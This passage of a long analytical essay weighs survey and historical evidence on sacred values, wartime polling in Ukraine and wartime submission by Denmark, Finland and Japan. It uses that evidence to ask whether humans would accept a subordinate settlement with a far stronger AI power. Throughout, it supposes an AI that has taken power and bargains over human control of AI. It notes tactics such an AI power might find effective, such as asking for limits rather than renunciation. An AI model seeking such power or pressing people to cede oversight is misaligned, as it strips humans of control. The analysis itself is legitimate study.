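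An AI power would find it hard to show that it was sincere. Apologizing would take it almost no effort, so people may doubt its apologies for the same reasons they doubt its promises.

### Whether absolutists give way over time

After a refusal, a negotiator may hope that public opinion will shift or that memories will fade. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) examines whether this happens with sacred values.

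In their first study they interviewed 1,200 adults, a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Their test for a sacred value was stricter than the one in 2007, which covered only whether people would compromise in return for benefits. To count as an absolutist, a person now had to say that Palestinians should not compromise on an issue "no matter how great the benefits or losses". Including losses brings the question closer to the choice humans would face if the alternative to a settlement with AI were defeat.

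By this stricter test, most people held several values sacred. Protecting the family was sacred to 91%, Palestinian rights over Jerusalem to 86%, sovereignty over the airspace and borders of a future state to 84%, and the right of return to 78%. But when the researchers asked people to rank eight values, those who had first been asked only about the conflict with Israel in general ranked sovereignty lowest on average. People ranked their sacred values, on average, only half a place above their other values.

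So a large majority can call sovereignty sacred and still rank it below other things. If a poll found that 84% of humans were unwilling to compromise on control over AI, whatever the benefits or losses, it would not show what they would do when they also had to protect their families.

The researchers then looked at social pressure. Before the ranking, they reminded some participants that Palestinians strongly support sovereignty over their borders and airspace, and others that Israel insists on denying it. A control group thought about the conflict in general. The score below compares the rank people gave sovereignty with the average rank of their other values. A higher score means sovereignty mattered more to them.

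| | Control group | Reminded of Palestinian support | Reminded of Israeli opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who held sovereignty sacred | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| People who did not | −1.93 | −0.97 | −0.59 |

Sheikh and colleagues conclude that absolutists are relatively immune to social influence, while other people value sovereignty more when their own side supports it or the enemy opposes it. I would not rely much on this conclusion. Among people who did not hold sovereignty sacred, reminders about a different issue, the right of return, also raised sovereignty's score, by 0.86 and 0.79, compared with 0.97 and 1.34 for reminders about sovereignty. The control group contained only about 40 such people, who may simply have ranked sovereignty unusually low. The researchers also did not test the kind of influence a peacemaker would use, such as telling absolutists that many of their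 compatriots were ready to compromise.

In their second study they interviewed 555 Palestinians aged 11 to 19. People normally give less weight to events that are distant in time. Those who held the right of return sacred felt 0.73 points closer, on a ten-point scale, to the Nakba, the flight and expulsion of Palestinians in 1948, than those who did not. They were no less accurate than the others about how many years ago it happened.

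The absolutists also seemed more hopeful. Asked when Palestinians would return to their former lands, 17% of them said never, against 26% of the others. Among those who expected a return, absolutists expected it in about 16 years on average and the others in about 21. Both differences are statistically weak. If they are real, they suggest a problem for any subordinate settlement, because people who expect to recover soon what they have lost have less reason to accept the loss.

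The researchers also asked the young people to imagine an Israeli invasion in which Palestinians were organising a resistance. They asked whether the young people would seriously consider going on pilgrimage to Mecca instead, or going abroad to train so that they could serve their country later. Of those who held three issues sacred (East Jerusalem, the right of return and the refusal to recognise Israel), 75% refused the pilgrimage, against 61% of the others, and 65% refused the training, against 56%. Most of the others refused too, so much of the willingness to stay and resist came from something besides sacred values, at least as this survey measured them.

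### Iran's nuclear programme

Jerusalem has been holy for many centuries. Human control over AI has no such history, so it would be useful to know whether people can come to hold something new sacred within a few years. Something similar happened with salt, which Gandhi made a sacred cause in his campaign against British rule. Iran's nuclear programme is a more recent example, which researchers have studied in experiments.

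Iran's government describes its nuclear programme as an inalienable right. It has compared the dispute to Iran's struggle to nationalise its oil in the mid-twentieth century, and one minister compared the sanctions to those that non-Muslim Arabs imposed on the Prophet Muhammad and his followers. Some Iranians seem to have adopted this view. In a first survey of 75 Iranians, eight held the programme sacred, and those eight expected more public anger at a deal when it included $40 billion from the European Union. Eight people are too few to show much, and the survey did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons.

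Dehghani, Atran and colleagues repeated the work with 1,997 Iranians in two experiments, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010). In the first, 1,418 people considered a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. One group read only this deal. A second group read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and a third that Iran would face more sanctions if it refused. In the second experiment, 579 people read the same deals with nuclear weapons in place of nuclear energy.

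About 14% held nuclear energy sacred and 13% held nuclear weapons sacred. For energy, the money and the threat of sanctions had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. When the deal came with either one, absolutists approved of it less and expected more public anger. Other people's answers hardly changed, whereas in the 2007 results incentives made non-absolutists less hostile. For weapons, neither the money nor the threat backfired.

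The researchers think nuclear energy matters more to Iranians as a question of sovereignty, and participants did link it more strongly than weapons to respect, religious duty and national value. Many Iranian clerics also say that Islam forbids using nuclear weapons. But only 75 people held weapons sacred, compared with 193 for energy, so the experiment on weapons could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference in backfire between energy and weapons fell short of significance for anger and was far from significant for approval.

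A minority of 14% can matter a great deal if it includes the people in charge. Absolutists on either issue were more common inside Iran (15%) than among Iranians abroad (10%), and they felt closer to the regime. The sample was recruited online and was 83% male and mostly university-educated, so it is weak evidence of the true share in the population.

A few years later, in July 2015, Iran's leaders nevertheless agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit the nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It would run about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, and it would admit inspectors. Unlike the deal in the experiments, this one let Iran keep its programme, so its leaders could accept limits on enrichment while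 saying they had never given up the right to it.

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran later broke its limits. In 2025 his officials demanded that Iran stop all enrichment, and Iran refused. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. In July Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran could not give up enrichment and called it a question of national pride.

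Iran's refusal is what one would expect if enrichment were sacred to its leaders, but they also had ordinary reasons to refuse, since a government whose enemies have just bombed it may want to keep the means of building a weapon. The contrast with 2015 is more useful. Iran accepted strict limits then because it did not have to give up the right to enrich, and it refused when the other side demanded that it give up that right. An AI power might get further by asking humans to limit their use of some technology than by asking them to renounce the right to it.

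### Would people refuse at a higher price?

All of these deals were hypothetical, so settlers who rejected $1 billion a year gave up no real money, and students who spoke of violence did not have to take part in any. Some of the evidence is even less direct because it comes from people's predictions of how others on their own side would react.

The sums were also fairly small. Israel had about seven million people in 2007, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 per person. An AI power might be able to offer far more, and nobody in these experiments judged an offer that would have transformed their lives. Statements from the bombers' families and supporters suggest that a larger sum might only offend more, but these people were judging a payment for a death.

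*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) sets out the general objection. Psychologists have mostly studied respect for sacred values where little is at stake. As the stakes rise, people have to compromise, because they cannot spend without limit on every sacred cause. Pseudo-sacred values are those people call sacred but trade away when they have to.

Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, tested this idea with 212 business students in a negotiation exercise. Some students represented a company that wanted to harvest sugar pines, and others represented a Native American tribe to whom the land was sacred. A focus on sacred issues led to more failed negotiations, worse joint results and a lower opinion of the other side when both parties believed they had a good alternative to an agreement, but made no difference when both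 believed they had a poor one.

If people behaved like this towards a much stronger AI power, sacred values would rarely block a settlement, because the alternative would be a war they would probably lose. This holds only if the sacred value concerns the outcome, because people who held it sacred never to consent to such a settlement would refuse to sign whatever their odds of winning.

But the students were only acting. They had no attachment to the land, and breaking off the talks had no consequences for them outside the classroom. Ginges and colleagues went to the West Bank and Gaza partly because earlier experiments had relied on students and unrealistic scenarios. They found people with real attachments, but could not impose real consequences on them for refusing. Neither experiment tests how people who hold a sacred value respond to a real threat, which is the situation humans would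 face.

It is also uncertain how far the backfire effect extends beyond these groups. Sheikh and colleagues list replications in Iran, in Indonesia over Islamic law, and in India over Kashmir and the disputed mosque at Ayodhya. These disputes vary widely, but the same circle of researchers did much of the work. Ginges and Atran carried out the Indonesian research, and Douglas Medin, who co-wrote the 2007 study with them, worked on the Indian research. The experiment on Iranian nuclear weapons, where the effect did not appear, also came from this circle.

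Many of the tests were also one-sided, meaning that the researchers counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which makes a result look stronger. On a two-sided test, the finding that Iranian absolutists approved less of a deal with money or threats attached would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the finding on anger would pass it. A new study by an independent team that published its predictions in advance would be more valuable than another replication by the same group.

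### From refusal to fighting

Ángel Gómez, Scott Atran and colleagues (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*, interviewed combatants in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and ran online studies. They found that people were most willing to make costly sacrifices when they held values they would not negotiate and felt completely at one with their group. Fighters also gave more weight to each side's spiritual strength than to its weapons and numbers. If humans judged an AI power in the same way, a display of its material superiority might discourage them less than bargaining theory assumes.

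These interviews come closer to real sacrifice than any survey of hypothetical deals, but the combatants had already gone to war, so the interviews cannot show how many people with the same values stayed at home. The war may also have produced some of the combatants' values. Sheikh and colleagues point out that once people decide to fight for something sacred, their commitment to violence can itself become sacred.

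They also mention the American revolutionaries, who took on the greatest military power of their age. But the revolutionaries won, and people remember successful rebels better than those who considered the odds and gave in. A better test would be to record what people held sacred before a war began, and then see who fought, fled or accepted the terms.

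## Ukraine since 2022: what people would give up to end a war

The war in Ukraine comes closer to that test than any survey about an imagined deal. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, backed separatists in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk (together called Donbas), and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Since then, researchers have repeatedly asked Ukrainians what they would give up to end the fighting. Respondents were living through the war, and governments were discussing real terms under which Ukraine would lose land or independence.

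Ukraine could lose Donbas and still govern itself, but accepting a government in Kyiv controlled by Moscow would be a subordinate settlement. In 2022, most Ukrainians refused to give up land or accept Russian control. Since then, opposition to giving up land has weakened a good deal, while opposition to Russian control hardly has.

### Choosing between strategies for the war

In late July 2022, three political scientists ran an experiment with a representative sample of 1,160 Ukrainians from the regions that Russia was not contesting. They published it as *At Any Cost* and repeated it with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) compares the two sets of results.

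In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of options that differ in several features and choose one option from each pair. Because researchers set the features at random, they can estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose an option.

In this case the options were strategies that President Volodymyr Zelensky might follow over the next three months of the war. Each strategy had five features:

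| Feature | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No concessions | Recognise Crimea as Russian | Recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Military deaths | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | None | 5% | 15% |
| Likely outcome | Russian troops leave and Ukraine may join the European Union (EU) or NATO, the Western military alliance | Russian troops leave and Ukraine stays neutral, outside both | A ceasefire and a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv |

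In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government than if it led to full independence. They were 20 points less likely to choose one that recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian than one that conceded nothing. Deaths and nuclear risk mattered much less. In the repeat study, even their highest levels changed the likelihood of choosing a strategy by less than 6 points when the two strategies also differed in territory or outcome. People did care about deaths, because they chose the strategy with fewer deaths when both led to the same territory and outcome.

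If people weighed costs against benefits, high death tolls should put them off more when there is less to gain. Dill and colleagues found no sign of this in either survey.

When people could avoid a Russian-controlled government by choosing the other strategy, 79% did so in 2022. In an article republished by Asia Times, the researchers explain that the others accepted Russian control because they put restoring Ukraine's territory first. The researchers also estimated that it would take about 12 million more civilian deaths, or the certainty of a nuclear attack, to put people off a strategy as strongly as Russian control did. But 12 million is 500 times the highest civilian toll in the survey, so the estimate assumes that people would react to millions of deaths in proportion to their reaction to thousands. The estimate is better evidence that the death tolls in the survey had little effect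 on people's choices than that people would accept millions of deaths.

The repeat study tested whether fewer people would refuse if the war brought more deaths and a higher nuclear risk. Half of the participants saw the original figures. The other half saw strategies covering a whole year, with up to 160,000 military deaths and up to a 45% risk of a nuclear strike. When they could reject a Russian-controlled government, 76% of the first group and 77% of the second did so. The highest nuclear risk was three times as high in the second group, but it reduced support for a strategy by only 4 points more than in the first.

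The larger change was over time:

| | July 2022 | Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on choice | −36 points | −31 points |
| Effect of recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian | −20 points | −12 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Chose full territory when Russian control was not at issue | 72% | 65% |

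The experiment has three limits when applied to a settlement with AI. It gave each strategy a likely outcome but did not vary the odds of reaching it, so it shows how many deaths people would accept for independence but not whether they would fight for a one-in-ten chance of it. Nobody had to choose between signing away independence and losing it in battle, so the experiment cannot show whether people objected to consenting to the loss or to the loss itself. And only the Russian-controlled option left Russian troops in the country, so some people may have rejected it more because of the soldiers than because of the government.

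### The polling series on land

Since May 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a Ukrainian polling organisation, has read people the same two statements about land and asked which one they agree with more. KIIS's *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions* gives them in English. One is that Ukraine "may give up some of its territories" in order "to achieve peace as quickly as possible and maintain independence". The other is that Ukraine should not give up any land at all, even if refusing prolongs the war and puts independence at risk.

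The KIIS question is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one, because it mentions no money and both of its statements mention independence. Choosing the second statement means accepting a risk to independence in order to keep land.

| When KIIS asked | Give up no land | May give up some land |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | 82–87% | 8–10% |
| October 2023 | 80% | 14% |
| December 2023 | 74% | 19% |
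| May 2024 | 55% | 32% |
| October 2024 | 58% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 51% | 38% |
| February to March 2025 | 50% | 39% |
| May to June 2025 | 52% | 38% |
| September to October 2025 | 54% | 38% |
| November to December 2025 | 53% | 33% |

The early figures come from Ukrinform's *Some 74% of Ukrainians reject any territorial concessions to Russia*, and those for 2024 mostly from Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians against territorial concessions*. The 2025 figures come from Opanasenko's *KIIS poll*, Kyiv Post, Euromaidan Press' *KIIS* (2025) and Pohorilov's *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line* (2026).

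Since January 2026, KIIS has also asked about a specific deal, described in UA.News' *A consistent number of Ukrainians refuse to give up the Donbas*. Ukraine would withdraw from the part of Donbas it still holds, including Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and Russia would take control there. In return, the United States and Europe would give Ukraine security guarantees. In January, 52% categorically rejected the deal and 40% said they would accept it. The figures were 57% and 36% in April, 60% and 33% in July and August, and 61% and 35% in October, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026) and its earlier reports.

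Wartime polls can overstate refusal if people are afraid to sound disloyal. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026) notes that in one KIIS survey, trust in Zelensky was 61% when people gave their own opinion but 53% when they reported an acquaintance's. KIIS tried the same method on half of its January 2026 sample, so that month's figure on Donbas may not be strictly comparable with later ones. But Good Authority's *Ukrainians don’t think much of Putin’s peace plan* reports a list experiment, a method that hides each person's answer to a sensitive question, and concludes that social pressure was not behind the opposition to Russia's terms. The polls also miss people under occupation, people who have fled abroad, and soldiers at the front, many of whom oppose concessions.

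Слово и дело's *Каждый пятый респондент теперь считает выход с территорий приемлемой ценой немедленного мира* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,200 people from late October 2026, in which 45% found losing land that Ukraine holds acceptable, on various conditions, for an immediate ceasefire, and 45% found it unacceptable. Opposition was weaker than in the KIIS poll, probably partly because the online poll's wording let people accept the loss as a temporary freeze without formally giving up the land.

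### Losing land in fact and recognising the loss in law

A ceasefire along the front line can leave Russia in control of a region, so that Ukraine loses the land in fact, while the legal border stays where it was. Ukraine would recognise the loss in law if it signed a document accepting that the land belongs to Russia.

The general KIIS question does not distinguish between the two, so at the end of 2025 KIIS also asked about three kinds of concession separately. Interfax-Ukraine's *Більше половини українців категорично проти будь-яких територіальних поступок* gives the answers:

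| Concession | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over land that Ukraine still controls | 66% | 18% |
| Officially recognise some territories as part of Russia | 58% | 25% |
| Freeze the front line without recognising any land as Russian | 50% | 39% |

More people would accept losing land in practice than giving it up legally, though half rejected even the freeze. Handing over land that Ukraine still controls was the least acceptable option. So people also seem to distinguish land that Russia has taken from land they would have to agree to leave.

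Zelensky made the same distinction in November 2026. Стандарт's *Зеленски категоричен* quotes him as saying that a voluntary withdrawal from Donbas would amount to losing the war. He explained that he meant a decision by Ukrainians themselves to leave their land, not a retreat under military pressure. This fits a value on consent, since both withdrawals could give up the same territory. It also fits a more practical concern, because an army that is driven out has at least inflicted losses on the attacker.

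Opposition to recognising a loss in law may also be weakening, but without turning into acceptance. In May and June 2025, 68% opposed it and 24% would accept it. By the end of the year opposition had dropped to 58%, but acceptance was only 25%, so most of the change was a rise in the share who were undecided. Another survey, by the Democratic Initiatives Foundation and the Razumkov Center, asked about recognising the occupied territories in general. Odessa Journal's *Survey* reports that 81% found this unacceptable, down from 90% in August 2023.

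### What security guarantees change

Guarantees make the most difference to whether Ukrainians would accept a freeze. At the end of 2025, 39% would accept one on its own. In July and August 2026, 59% would accept a freeze in return for substantial funding and arms, and 31% rejected it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Вивід військ з Донбасу в обмін на гарантії безпеки* (2026). Dovhaniuk's *Poll* reports that in September 2026, 69% agreed to a freeze without legal recognition if Ukraine was also moving towards the EU and NATO. Euromaidan Press reports 74% support for a similar package a year earlier.

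People are less willing to give up land that Ukraine holds, even for guarantees. At the end of 2025, 18% would accept giving up such land with nothing in return. About a month later, 40% would give up the rest of Donbas for guarantees, though the two questions also differed in other ways. By October 2026 that share had fallen to 35%, and only 7% would agree without much hesitation. In 2024, 71% said that Ukraine should definitely or probably not trade territory for NATO membership, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian optimism about war clashes with European skepticism in new poll*.

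Unlike the payments that cause the backfire effect, a guarantee protects independence instead of putting a price on it. This may be why guarantees made concessions more acceptable to many Ukrainians.

### The peace proposals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defence, called a return to Ukraine's pre-2014 borders unrealistic and ruled out NATO membership for Ukraine. By the end of the year, KIIS was asking Ukrainians about two competing peace packages. One required Ukraine to officially recognise Russia's territorial gains, withdraw from some land it still held and accept a much smaller army, without reliable security guarantees. The European alternative would freeze the front line, with security guarantees and no recognition. In RBC-Ukraine's *Fatigue is not surrender* (2025), the KIIS director, Anton Hrushetskyi, says more than 70% of Ukrainians rejected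 the first and more than 70% were ready to accept the second.

The United States proposed a new plan in October 2026. According to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), which summarises a report in The Economist, Donbas would become a demilitarised zone, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in exchange for EU membership and an investment programme, and Russia would get relief from sanctions. Kyiv refused to surrender territory, and Vladimir Putin insisted that Donbas had always been Russian. NV's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) repeats a harsher account from one unnamed source in the Ukrainian government, in which Washington wanted a full withdrawal with nothing in return.

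The offer changed again in November, when American negotiators at talks in Abu Dhabi asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas if it could join NATO (Harmash 2026, *US floated idea of Ukraine ceding Donbas for NATO membership, Zelenskiy says*). Zelensky did not accept. Outlook India's *The Price Of Ukraine's NATO Ambition* points out that nobody had published a text, so it was unclear whether Ukraine would only have to withdraw its troops or would have to recognise the land as Russian. Moscow has consistently opposed Ukraine's membership, and all 32 NATO members would have to approve it. The talks ended without a breakthrough.

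Zelensky said he could put a full settlement to a referendum if it included credible guarantees, a strong army and money for reconstruction. In a Rating Group poll from late November 2026, 72% of Ukrainians said a referendum should decide on any territorial concessions, according to Report's *Опрос* (2026). Half said peace mattered more than any victory, and 40% said the opposite. Only 10% would regard signing a peace agreement now as a defeat, but the question did not specify the terms, and a population that badly wants peace can still refuse the particular terms on offer.

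### A sacred value or a calculation?

Ukrainians may refuse concessions because they hold their land and independence sacred, however much they suffer in the war. They may also refuse because they expect a concession to lead to further demands or to the abuse of people left under Russian rule. In that case, they have judged that conceding would have worse consequences than fighting on.

Many Ukrainians expect another attack. In KIIS surveys from January 2026, which Re:Russia's *Between the Inevitable and the Unreliable* (2026) discusses, 57% were sure that Russia would attack again even if Ukraine had guarantees, and another 26% put the odds at even. Counting the first group as 100%, the second as 50% and everyone else as zero, the average expected chance of another attack is 70%. Someone who believes that a deal has only a 30% chance of holding has good reason to keep Kramatorsk, whether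 or not it is sacred. Zelensky similarly argues that no guarantee can protect a country from new demands once it has voluntarily given something away. This is the commitment problem described earlier, and it is worse here because the land itself would help Russia in the next war.

Ukrainians also have grounds to fear abuse under Russian rule. New Lines Institute (2026) documents forced conscription, the imprisonment of civilians and the indoctrination of children in occupied Ukraine. Hrushetskyi describes the choice as either resistance or a surrender that carries an almost inevitable risk of genocide.

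The conjoint experiment is the best evidence for a sacred value, because refusal of Russian control stayed at about 76% when the researchers raised the war's toll. Dill and colleagues argue that Ukrainians who refuse are trying to do more than save Ukrainian lives overall. But someone who fears genocide might refuse in order to save lives, expecting Russian control to kill more people than any strategy in the survey.

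The effect of guarantees is the best evidence that people weigh the consequences of losing land. Acceptance of a freeze was 20 points higher when KIIS included a promise of weapons and money, which would not have persuaded people who refused to lose land whatever they got in return. At most, the 31% who still rejected the freeze believe that Ukraine must never lose land, even de facto, and some of them may distrust the promise instead. The online poll from October 2026 also partly separates concern about consequences from refusal on principle. The most common answer, at 29%, was that losing land was "rather unacceptable" because it would encourage Russia to attack again. Only 16% chose "categorically unacceptable", the answer for people who wanted to fight on at least until Ukraine had restored its borders of 2022.

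Many Ukrainians would also give up land to protect independence. In 2024 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked Ukrainians to choose between losing occupied land and regaining all of it as a demilitarised, neutral country. Kyiv Post reports that 45% chose losing the land and 26% chose regaining it on those terms, while 29% did not know. The poll gave no option to refuse both.

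People whom the war has hit harder are more open to concessions, which seems to be a response to the war's costs. In October 2026, 45% of people in the east would consider giving up the rest of Donbas for security guarantees, compared with 35% nationally. But Dill and colleagues found that when people compared strategies, the hardest-hit were no more sensitive to deaths or nuclear risk than others.

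Calculation explains much of the refusal to give up land, though a minority would probably refuse on any terms. It is unclear whether calculation also explains the refusal to accept Russian control. A better experiment would also randomly vary the chance that Russia attacks again and how it treats people under its rule. If most people still refused when the chance of attack was as low as possible and the treatment as good as possible, it would be hard to call the refusal a calculation.

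Under either explanation, it matters that most Ukrainians think they can win. In July and August 2026, 77% agreed that Russia was advancing slowly with heavy losses and that Ukraine could go on resisting effectively, while 12% thought the situation hopeless. In September, 79% expected Ukraine to win. People who thought they had a one in a hundred chance against an AI power might answer differently, unless they were refusing to consent to a settlement whatever their chances.

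### How long refusal lasts

Ukrainians became less opposed to giving up land as the war went on. Matsiyevsky (2023) wrote that Ukrainian society was bound to reject any plan for "peace in exchange for territory", since only 8 to 10% were willing to make concessions. But in KIIS polls, the share who would give up no land fell from 84% in May 2023 to 55% within a year. *Growing number of Ukrainians would reluctantly give up territory to save lives* (O’Loughlin 2024) found that only half wanted to fight on until Ukraine had regained all its territory, including Crimea.

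Projecting that fall forward would also have given a wrong forecast. At 29 points a year, refusal would have disappeared by the spring of 2026, but 53% still refused at the end of 2025. The less committed started changing their minds after little more than a year of fighting, and the shift slowed after about two. Each poll sampled different people, so the results cannot show whether the same individuals held out throughout. Refusal of Russian control fell by only 2 or 3 points in two and a half years.

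Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war has changed faster than their opinions about giving up land. The share ready to endure it for as long as necessary was 65% in January 2026, 48% in April and 61% by early August. An adversary's offer would have met a more tired public in April than in August.

Outside pressure has not obviously weakened refusal. In October 2026, while KIIS was interviewing, the United States announced a "diesel deal" with Russia and put new pressure on Ukraine. *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the United States eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave to Ukraine. The share of respondents who categorically rejected giving up Donbas for guarantees was 57% before the announcement and 62% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. In Kyiv, rejection rose from 62% to 69% between April and August,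 during a Russian bombing campaign against the city, but a national sample of about 1,000 includes too few people from Kyiv for this to be strong evidence.

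## Denmark, Finland and Japan, 1939 to 1945: three answers to a demand to submit

Ukraine's war is not over, so nobody can yet compare the losses from refusal with what it has saved. That comparison is easier for three governments that faced a much stronger power during the Second World War. Denmark submitted within hours. Finland fought, lost and gave up land. Japan, which had started its own war, surrendered when it was close to ruin.

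### Denmark: submission under protest

Denmark signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in May 1939. At about four in the morning on 9 April 1940, German troops crossed the border and landed in Copenhagen, while the German envoy handed a memorandum to the foreign minister, Peter Munch. In it, Germany claimed to be protecting Denmark from a British and French attack, demanded that the Danes offer no resistance, and promised to respect their territory and political independence.

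The ministers and King Christian X could expect to gain almost nothing by refusing. German bombers were over Copenhagen, the country is flat and borders Germany, and no ally could have arrived in time. General William Prior, who commanded the army, wanted to fight anyway. The king and the government ordered a ceasefire after about two hours, when fewer than 30 Danes had died. In the bargaining model, Germany's chance of winning was so close to 1 that a longer fight would have achieved little and killed more people.

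The Danish government announced that it was submitting "under protest". For the next three years it dealt with the occupiers mainly through its Foreign Ministry, as though Germany were an ordinary foreign country. Danes could therefore obey without conceding that Germany had any right to be there, which would matter to people who value consent.

Norway received a similar demand on the same morning and refused. It had mountains, more distance from Germany and some hope of British help. It held out for two months, then its king and government left for London and a Nazi commissioner ruled the country. Denmark kept its king, parliament, courts and police. In March 1943 it held a parliamentary election, in which the Danish Nazis won about 2% of the vote.

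Germany did not keep its promise not to interfere, and Danish self-government came to mean helping the occupier, sometimes against other Danes. In 1941 Germany pressed Denmark into handing over torpedo boats. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, Danish police arrested communists at German insistence, and parliament then banned their party, although the constitution protected it. In November Denmark joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's agreement with other states against communism. Danish farms also supplied Germany with food throughout the war.

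The Danish government reached its limit in August 1943, when Germany responded to a wave of strikes and sabotage by demanding that it ban strikes and public meetings and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused and resigned. German forces imposed martial law on 29 August, and the Danish navy sank many of its own ships to keep them out of German hands. Senior civil servants kept running the administration.

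Ministers who had accepted occupation refused to pass a law to execute Danes for resisting it. They stopped lending their authority to the occupation but did not start a war, as one would expect of people who cared more about their own conduct than about the outcome. They also had ordinary practical reasons to refuse by then, since Germany had lost at Stalingrad and in North Africa, and the strikes showed that many Danes had turned against cooperation.

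Five weeks later Germany tried to round up Denmark's Jews. Danes ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden, and Germany deported fewer than 500. Three years of submission had probably delayed the round-up until a time when Danes were more willing to resist it and Sweden was willing to take the refugees, though the cabinet could not have counted on this in April 1940.

### Finland: refusing, and losing more

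In the autumn of 1939 Finland had fewer than four million people and the Soviet Union about 170 million. Joseph Stalin feared that Germany might attack Leningrad through Finland. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser, recounts that Stalin first tried "friendly persuasion" and then threatened war. He wanted a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, islands in the Gulf of Finland, the use of Finnish ports, and a border further from Leningrad. The Polish historian Materski considers the demand to station Soviet troops in Finland, supposedly for Finland's own security, one of the most far-reaching.

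In exchange, Stalin also offered a piece of Soviet Karelia about twice as large as the land he was asking for. This was a poor trade militarily, because the Soviet land was mostly remote forest, while the land near Leningrad lay on the Karelian Isthmus, which the Finns had fortified and which was the main invasion route into Finland.

Finnish leaders disagreed about what would happen if they refused. The foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought that Stalin was bluffing. Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim advised concessions because the army, which he would have to command, could not hold out for long. The government offered some islands and a small strip of the isthmus, but no base at Hanko. Stalin softened his terms several times. Sechser describes Soviet negotiators pointing at a map and repeatedly asking whether the Finns would "perhaps give up this island", hoping to find out how firm they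 were.

The talks failed, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. It set up a rival Finnish government under Otto Kuusinen, a communist exile. But the Finns fought much better than Stalin had expected, and the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. By March 1940 the Finnish army was close to exhaustion, and the government in Helsinki asked for peace.

| | What Stalin asked for in autumn 1939 | What Finland gave up in March 1940 |
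|---|---|---|
| Karelian Isthmus | A strip near Leningrad | All of it, including Viipuri, one of Finland's largest cities |
| Hanko | A naval base | A naval base |
| Land in return | About twice the area that Finland would lose | None |
| Government | Finland's own | Finland's own |

About 25,000 Finns had died, and more than 400,000 had to leave their homes. Sechser concludes that both sides overestimated their bargaining positions. Finland would have lost less land and fewer lives by taking the deal, if Stalin had kept to it.

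Stalin's treatment of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania is the best evidence of how he would have treated Finland if it had accepted his demands. In September and October 1939 the Soviet Union demanded that they admit Soviet garrisons, and all three agreed. The following June it demanded new governments and the entry of more troops, and in August it annexed them. Keyes, an independent scholar, credits the Winter War with saving Finland's democratic government, though he thinks Finland escaped Kuusinen's republic only at the last minute.

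The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Finland's leaders could not know in October 1939 what would happen to the Baltic states, and Stalin may have had different plans for Finland from the start. He may also have dropped Kuusinen partly because he feared that Britain and France would join the war. But the Finns had reason to worry, because Czechoslovakia had given up its fortified border regions to Germany in 1938, and within six months Germany had occupied Prague.

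Finland was willing to bargain over some of its land. It offered some before the war, and its parliament approved the loss of far more afterwards. In 1941 Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union to recover the lost territory, but by 1944 it had lost that war too. It then ceded the land again, along with its outlet to the Arctic Ocean, paid reparations, and leased the Soviet Union a base close to Helsinki. For decades its governments took care not to offend Moscow. Yet Finland kept its elections, its courts and its own army, and so had more independence than Denmark had under occupation.

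### Japan: one condition

By the summer of 1945 Japan had no realistic chance of winning the war. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China set out their terms for Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration. *Surrender of Japan*, a collection of the official texts, includes the declaration and the messages that followed it.

The Allies offered Japan a subordinate settlement with a promise that it would end. Japan would lose its empire and keep its four main islands and some smaller ones. The Allies would occupy parts of the country, remove the people who had led it into war, and put war criminals on trial. Disarmed soldiers could go home, Japan could keep its peaceful industries, and the occupiers would leave once it had a peaceful government that its people had freely chosen. The Allies said they would not change these terms and that the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction".

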